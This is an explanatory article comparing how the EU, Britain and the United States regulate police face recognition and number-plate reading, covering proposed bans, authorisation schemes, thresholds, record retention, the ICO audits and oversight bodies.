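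In Congress, Senator Ed Markey and others have repeatedly introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which would bar federal agencies from using face recognition and some other remote biometric tools unless Congress authorised it. The bill covers gait and other immutable characteristics, so it would apply to some forms of re-identification, but not to matching people by their jackets or reading number plates. A February 2026 bill, the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, would ban immigration agents from using face recognition, but neither bill has become law.

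### One traffic camera, three legal systems

Suppose a city puts a camera above a road to reduce speeding. At first the software only detects vehicles and measures their speed. The city then switches on plate reading and sends fines to registered keepers. Some keepers reply that someone else was driving, so the city adds software that matches the driver's face.

| What the camera does | European Union | Britain | United States |
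|---|---|---|---|
| Detects vehicles and measures speed | General data protection law, if the video shows identifiable people or readable plates | Much the same, plus the camera code if used for surveillance | Few general rules, but some states forbid automated fines |
| Reads plates | Data protection law and any national rules on plates | The camera code and data protection law; possibly the planned law | State or city rules on plate readers, where they exist |
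| Matches drivers' faces | The ban on live searches or the high-risk rules, plus strict limits on biometric data | Strict necessity, the *Bridges* requirements and the planned law | Anything from a ban to no specific law |

Few rules apply to the camera in its first form in any of these places, particularly if it analyses each frame on the spot and sends out only a speed. In one respect, some American states' rules apply at an earlier step than Europe's, because they restrict the fine rather than the data. Texas, for example, banned red-light cameras in 2019.

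Britain and some American states have specific rules for plate reading, but the AI Act does not. For most drivers this is the step that matters, because it leads to a name and a fine. When someone looks up the plate's owner in the United States, the Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 applies. It restricts who can get personal information from vehicle records, but it exempts government agencies, including the police, so it would not prevent the fine.

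In the EU, the rules for the final step depend on how the city matches the faces. Comparing every driver live with a database of licence photographs would be real-time remote biometric identification in a public place. The Act bans this for law enforcement, and none of the exceptions covers speeding. Running the same search overnight might avoid that ban. But from December 2027, the high-risk rules will forbid police from running untargeted face searches with no link to a specific crime, threat or missing person.

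The city could instead compare each speeding driver only with the licence photograph of the car's registered keeper. The verification exemption is for confirming that people are who they claim to be, and a driver who passes a camera has made no such claim, though the city's lawyers might call this verification because the comparison is one-to-one. If the faces do not match, the city knows only that the keeper probably wasn't driving. Finding out who was would mean searching more photographs, which is identification.

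Whether the ban on live searches applies may also depend on the type of offence. The AI Act defines law enforcement in terms of criminal offences, but many European countries treat minor speeding as an administrative matter. A city there could argue that the ban does not apply, but a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice weakens that argument. The court held that traffic offences carrying penalty points can count as criminal under data protection law, even where national law calls them administrative. If the argument succeeded, face matching would still be high-risk, and the city would need a legal basis for using biometric data.

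Britain has a similar boundary. Speeding is a criminal offence, but driving in a bus lane usually leads to a civil penalty from the local council, as in the case of the man whose plate resembled the word KNITTER. The consultation defined a law enforcement purpose in terms of crime and public security, so whether the bill covers a council that matches faces in a bus lane will depend on its wording. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said that if she had an unpaid parking fine, she "would not expect this technology to be used for that", according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*.

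In the United States, San Francisco's ordinance would forbid the city to match faces, and Washington State would generally require a warrant to match them in real time. Illinois's biometric privacy law would not stop the police from matching faces. In a state with no law on face recognition, a driver would have to rely mainly on the Constitution for protection.

Under the EU's AI Act, a city that gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk takes on the legal duties of the company that supplied it. Switching on face matching can have this effect, even though it may take only a change in the software's settings. From December 2027, those duties include testing the system's accuracy, managing its risks and registering it before use.

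## Bans, limits and audits of the recognition step

The debate is about who, if anyone, should be allowed to use software that identifies the people and vehicles a camera detects. Hardly anyone objects to a camera that only detects them.

### Leaving it to the police

Police forces that use face recognition have generally argued that existing law is enough and that their own policies can settle the details. The Home Office (2024) likewise told campaigners that a "comprehensive legal framework" already governed the technology.

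Supporters argue that face recognition helps the victims of crime. Officers can't memorise thousands of faces, so a man wanted for rape can walk past a patrol unnoticed. Supporters say a camera can pick him out, and the software deletes the face data of everyone it doesn't match. They also argue that a force can tighten its own policy within days of finding a problem, whereas a new law takes years. Makers such as Flock add that their systems log every search, so police departments can catch officers who break the rules. Mark Rowley, the head of London's Metropolitan Police, plans to use more face recognition and more AI analysis of recorded footage, according to SC Media.

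The main objection is that the police would write the rules, apply them and check their own work. Between March 2023 and September 2024, London officers used Auror, a platform where retailers share shoplifting reports and camera footage, although their force had never approved it. *Free to use, never approved* (Heaton, 2026) reports that officers had about 500 accounts and uploaded details of 179 people, three of them under 18. The case involved file sharing rather than face recognition, but it shows how a tool can spread through a force before anyone has decided to adopt it.

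The force says its officers acted in good faith. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*, reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, issued a reprimand and an enforcement notice. The ICO acted in October 2026, two years after officers had stopped using the platform, which weakens any argument that existing law worked.

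The government now promises a new law, so it no longer fully defends this position, but it still wants the police to use the technology more. When the Home Office announced its consultation, it said it hoped for use "at significantly greater scale".

### Permission first

In *Home Office Consultation*, William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, argues that certain kinds of surveillance should be an offence unless the user meets conditions set by law. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 already treats phone tapping in roughly this way. Webster rejects self-regulation because he thinks these systems go beyond data processing and "embody the state surveillance of citizens".

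His conditions depend on the risk. For a low-risk use, an organisation would follow a code of practice and accept audits. For a medium-risk use, it would also send the regulator evidence that the technology works. A high-risk use would need the regulator's approval in advance, and the police could use the most intrusive tools only against very serious crime.

Gikay (2026) proposes in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* that an act of Parliament set general rules and safeguards, with more detailed regulations made under it. Liberty, the civil rights group, wants the act to list the permitted purposes and require independent authorisation.

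A single permission from an outside body can cover a whole face recognition operation, with an emergency procedure like the EU's for urgent cases. This is one reply to police who object that a suspect will be gone before anyone has read the application. Police ran 24 such operations in Croydon in six months, so the outside body would have had to read about one application a week.

Plate searches are much more common, with about 315 a day in Norfolk, Virginia, alone. A workable rule would require authorisation only for the most revealing searches, such as those covering a month of someone's movements.

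The two British regulators disagree about what the law should contain. Webster wants broad principles that will not go out of date, and codes of practice that the new regulator would write. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation* points out that data protection law already consists of broad principles, so a new law will add little unless it is more specific. The ICO would also prefer a government minister to write the codes, with Parliament's approval, so that the people responsible for policy settle any conflicts between laws.

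The ICO is more convincing on the first point, because a police force told only to be "proportionate" still doesn't know how long its watchlist can be. On the second point, Webster's approach has the advantage that the minister in charge of the police would not also write the rules for checking them.

### Prohibition even if it works

Big Brother Watch holds that no permit can make live face recognition acceptable. In Britain, people generally don't have to identify themselves to the police unless officers suspect them of something, but a face recognition camera checks everyone before there is any suspicion. This objection becomes stronger as the software improves, because a system that never misses a face can follow everyone. Limits on its use don't fully answer the objection, because a later government can put different people on the watchlist without installing new cameras.

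Even with better software, officers still choose whom to scan. Big Brother Watch found that when police in South Wales used a phone app to identify people in the street, they were almost four times as likely to scan non-white people as white people.

The groups that want bans differ over what to ban:

- Big Brother Watch wants to prohibit live face recognition by police and mass face recognition by anyone else in public places, including shops.
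- Privacy International, a London charity, would also prohibit identification by phone app, face recognition at protests, and software that infers emotions or behaviour.
- Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls for prohibition "in most cases".
- The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American digital rights group, wants to ban all government use but would let companies scan the faces of people who agree to it.

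The main objection to a ban is that police would lose arrests that the technology helps them make. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests using live face recognition in a year, including some of people suspected of rape or domestic abuse. A complete ban would also prevent field experiments that could show whether the technology reduces crime.

Campaigners can reply that the cameras scanned about 3,300 faces for each arrest, and that police would have found some of the arrested people without the cameras. Free countries forbid other methods that would catch criminals, such as searching every house in a street.

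The value of limits depends largely on whether they last. In New Orleans, police received live face alerts for two years despite an ordinance against using face recognition for general surveillance, but in Wales, one man's lawsuit forced changes to the rules. Campaigners are preparing for limits instead of a ban. Big Brother Watch would accept the EU's rules as a minimum, and Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint list of "minimum, necessary" protections.

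A ban on face recognition alone would have done nothing for Lindsey Isaacs, who spent 13 days in jail after a correct plate reading.

### The same product after an update

Webster wants the regulator to approve types of technology, not individual systems. That would save a lot of work, but even approving each system separately would leave a gap, because an approved system can change in ways that matter:

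| Change after approval | Example |
|---|---|
| New model | MegaDetector's confidence values shifted between versions, so the same threshold no longer meant the same thing |
| Lower threshold | False alerts rose from 7 to 21 when testers lowered Corsight's threshold from 55 to 50 |
| Longer watchlist | Ten times as many faces produce roughly ten times as many false alerts |
| Different camera | The hit rate in Cardiff dropped after staff replaced cameras without the usual adjustments |

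These effects multiply. If a force lowers the threshold as in the table, uses a watchlist ten times as long and moves its cameras to a street twice as busy, it can expect about 3 × 10 × 2 = 60 times as many false alerts, even though the product's name and certificate stay the same.

The EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A new model could count, but a longer watchlist might not. An approval could instead state the longest list, the lowest threshold and the smallest usable face image, and lapse as soon as a force goes outside those limits.

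### Half the actors in Chelmsford

Testing only the face-matching software can show that it compares good pictures accurately, but not whether the street camera supplies them.

Essex Police used a live facial recognition system from Corsight, an Israeli company. When the National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's software on recorded street video, the hit rate was between 83 and 94 percent, depending on the threshold. University of Cambridge researchers tested the system in use by having 188 actors walk past police camera vans in Chelmsford. According to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, the system correctly identified only about half of the actors on the watchlist, but false alerts were extremely rare.

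The two tests may have used different thresholds, and the cameras and crowds also differed. We can't tell from the overall figure which of these mattered. If the software recognises 95 percent of the listed faces that reach it, but only half of all listed people are identified, then only about 53 percent of them produced a usable face image (0.50 ÷ 0.95). A better matching algorithm would then barely help, but moving the van might. Finding out where the system misses people requires a record of how many faces each step received and passed on.

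The system was also more likely to identify male actors than female ones, and Black actors than those from other ethnic groups. The laboratory had found more false matches for Black people. Both findings can be true, because the first concerns people on the watchlist and the second concerns people who are not on it.

Essex Police last used live facial recognition on August 26, 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The Information Commissioner's Office said the force had to reduce the risks before using it again. Big Brother Watch says the force had by then scanned 2.5 million people with a system it "had not even tested".

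A test that ends when the alert appears also does not measure how people respond to it. Such a test would not have shown that a school principal in Baltimore County could overlook a cancelled gun alert, or that a Florida investigator would leave evidence out of a warrant application.

### Ten safeguards

Short of a ban, each of these measures deals with a different kind of failure:

| Measure | Who would do it | Where a version exists |
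|---|---|---|
| Recognition off by default | Makers and system administrators | Bans such as San Francisco's have this effect for faces |
| Separate authorisation to switch it on | A court or independent body | EU, for live police searches; Washington State |
| Fixed and published threshold | The regulator sets the limit and the force publishes it | British guidance suggests a maximum false alert rate |
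| Logs for each step | Makers build them and forces keep them | EU, in part, from December 2027 |
| Field tests by outsiders | Laboratories or universities | Washington State requires field tests, but not by outsiders |
| Hotlist expiry | The agency that made the entry | Los Angeles, for entries typed in by hand |
| Short retention | The force or its supplier | New Hampshire and Virginia, for plates |
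| A recorded reason for every search | The officer, with checks by a supervisor | California, for plates |
| Disclosure to the accused | Police and prosecutors | Washington State and Maryland, for faces |
| Reporting of false alerts | The force | London, for faces; Oak Park, Illinois, for plates |

Keeping recognition off by default would stop a police force from acquiring it by accident. Webster points out that suppliers can now add face recognition to plate readers and drones. But the rule has to cover whoever controls the setting. The New Orleans alerts came from a private camera network, so a setting controlled by the police would have made no difference. In Britain, too, the police own very few of the cameras in public places.

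Separate authorisation probably wouldn't have helped Robert Dillon, the Florida man police arrested after a 93 percent match. The suspect had tried to lead a child away, so a judge would very likely have approved a face search. Separate authorisation might have stopped the Oklahoma deputy who looked up a month of Melissa Kyle's journeys because she had a California plate. Without the lookup, he probably wouldn't have found the 91 pounds of methamphetamine in her car.

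Fixing the similarity threshold would prevent operators from lowering it whenever a search finds nothing. Publishing the number is of little use by itself, because products use different scales. A better rule would set the highest acceptable false alert rate for the longest list in use and require the threshold to be recalculated after every update. Most plate alerts have no similarity threshold. The nearest equivalent is a rule against partial plates on the hotlist, which would have prevented the alert that matched 34 DTM to a car with plate 34 10 DTM.

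Expiry dates would limit the damage from wrong hotlist entries like those that led police to stop three Colorado drivers repeatedly. If a wrong entry gives a driver a 5 percent chance of being stopped each day, the chance of at least one stop is 14 percent over three days and 79 percent over 30. But correct entries for stolen cars would expire too, so the system could prompt the agency to confirm each entry before it expires. This check might also have removed the outdated record that led officers to hold Brian Hofer at gunpoint.

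### Records that someone else can check

The AI Act will require systems that identify people remotely to log when each use started and ended, which database they searched, which images led to a match, and who verified the result. These logs would make it easier to reconstruct a false match, but the requirement doesn't cover people the system missed or candidates an officer rejected.

If a shared log had been attached to the warrant application in Dillon's case, the judge would have seen that a crime analyst's searches had found nothing and would have had reason to ask questions.

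Disclosure to the accused usually comes too late to prevent an arrest. Washington State requires police to tell defendants before trial that they used face recognition, but prosecutors dropped the charges against Dillon before trial. Disclosure is more useful to someone who is still in jail or facing a conviction, because a defence lawyer can ask how many candidates the search returned and who ranked second. It could prevent an arrest only if police gave the same information to the judge asked to sign the warrant.

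California requires anyone with access to plate records to log the purpose of each search. British police also had to log a justification whenever they looked up personal data, until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed this duty. The government argued that an officer who misuses a system is unlikely to enter an honest reason. That is true, but even a false reason gives a supervisor something to check against the case file. Some officers have typed "hehehe" and "la la la la" as their reasons, so logging helps only if supervisors read the entries.

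Field tests and reports of false alerts measure different errors. Field tests can count missed matches, but false alerts are so rare that a small test may not produce any. If a test produces none in n passes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 6,000 would take about 18,000 passes without a false alert, or about 96 walks by each of the 188 actors in Chelmsford.

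Police can count false alerts much more easily, because they already scan millions of faces. To be useful, their reports should also give the number of alerts, the number of stops and the size of the watchlist. Such reports might have exposed the misread plates in Roseville in less than two years, though they would not have prevented the first wrongful stop.

### How long to keep the records

New Hampshire limits the storage of plate readings to three minutes, Virginia to 21 days and Britain to a year. Early deletion is one of the few measures that also protect people from hackers and from officers who lie about their reasons for a search, because deleted records can't be searched. If Oklahoma's cameras had followed New Hampshire's rule, the deputy would have found almost nothing about Kyle's trip.

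Early deletion can also remove evidence that helps an innocent person. Police first heard Dillon's name 43 days after the incident for which they arrested him, so under Virginia's 21-day rule the plate readings would normally have been deleted by then. The lack of any sightings was only weak evidence of his innocence, but in another case plate readings could provide an alibi.

One compromise is to restrict access to records before deleting them. Officers could search the last few days of records for a stated reason, while older records would stay locked unless a judge or a defendant asked for them. This would protect drivers from officers who search out of curiosity, but not from hackers who break into the system.

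Face images need separate rules because police use them to build watchlists. Under national guidance, British forces should delete the watchlist for a live operation within 24 hours of the operation ending. But the custody photographs from which police compile the list can remain on file for years. In 2012, the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police's policy of keeping photographs of unconvicted people was unlawful. Fourteen years later, Webster still describes the retention of custody images as a concern and wants Parliament to settle it in the new law.

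In a survey for the ICO, 61 percent of people considered effectiveness more important than transparency and accepted that police might not always tell the public when they use face recognition. This gives some support to the police view, but 81 percent agreed that officers should review matches manually. Many also wanted clear rules on how long police keep images and who can see them.

### 107 recommendations for five forces

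The ICO has audited how five police forces in England and Wales handle the data behind face recognition. Its report of August 18, 2026 made 107 recommendations, according to Winson, in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part. The ICO found problems in five areas:

- senior oversight, accountability and training
- whether staff understood their roles and responsibilities
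- records of what personal information police use, where it comes from and who receives it
- the sources of images for searches after the event, and how long forces keep them
- checks for accuracy, unfairness and bias

The total of 107 includes suggestions for good practice as well as legal requirements, so it is not a count of breaches. It also covers only five of the 43 regional forces in England and Wales. Still, several of the safeguards in the table depend on practices that these forces did not follow consistently. For example, a force can't reliably delete an image on time if it doesn't know where the image came from.

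Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, reports that compliance was better for live face recognition than for searches after the event. Live cameras get most of the public attention, but nearly all the known wrongful arrests, most of them in the United States, began with searches after the event. Record-keeping in Britain is therefore weaker for the kind of search that probably needs it most.

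Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the ICO, warned that a growing number of forces are starting to use live face recognition with no experience of using it in public places. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* lists seven areas where police are introducing it, including Greater Manchester, Surrey and Hampshire. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) recommends that every force routinely test for bias from the software's design, its training data and the make-up of the watchlist. Laboratory tests of the software can't cover the watchlist, because only the force knows who is on it.

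### A watchdog without a known budget

Webster has welcomed the oversight body that the Home Office plans, which would absorb his own role. But the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's statement also listed what the plan leaves open, including:

- Who will decide whether a particular use of the technology works and is acceptable?
- How will national technical and operational standards come about?
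- What will "meaningful oversight" involve in practice?
- Who will make shops and other businesses comply, and how?
- Will the body have enough money and expertise?

Approving a type of product does not involve checking a force's actual threshold, watchlist and camera positions. Webster has seen differences in how forces run live operations, so product approval alone would not make their practices consistent. He wants inspectors to visit forces and check that watchlist images were properly authorised and deleted on time. He also wants the regulator to be able to order a force to stop using the technology for serious failures.

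Such powers would be a considerable change. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition* notes that the biometrics commissioner for England and Wales currently has no legal role in independently overseeing how police use images and recordings. Scotland has had a statutory code on such use since 2022, although its police had not yet used live face recognition. The ICO would keep its own powers over police data and warns that two regulators could give forces contradictory instructions.

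Inspecting businesses would take far more staff than inspecting the police. If one team can visit one organisation a week for 45 weeks a year, it can inspect each of the 43 regional police forces annually. Facewatch, one supplier of face recognition to shops, says more than 125 businesses use its software. Visiting those businesses alone once a year would take almost three more teams.

A vacancy can also leave a watchdog unable to act. By law, only the Biometrics Commissioner can decide certain police applications to keep people's biometric data. The post was vacant for a long period, and Webster says a considerable backlog of applications built up. He wants the new law to let deputies make these decisions when the post is vacant.
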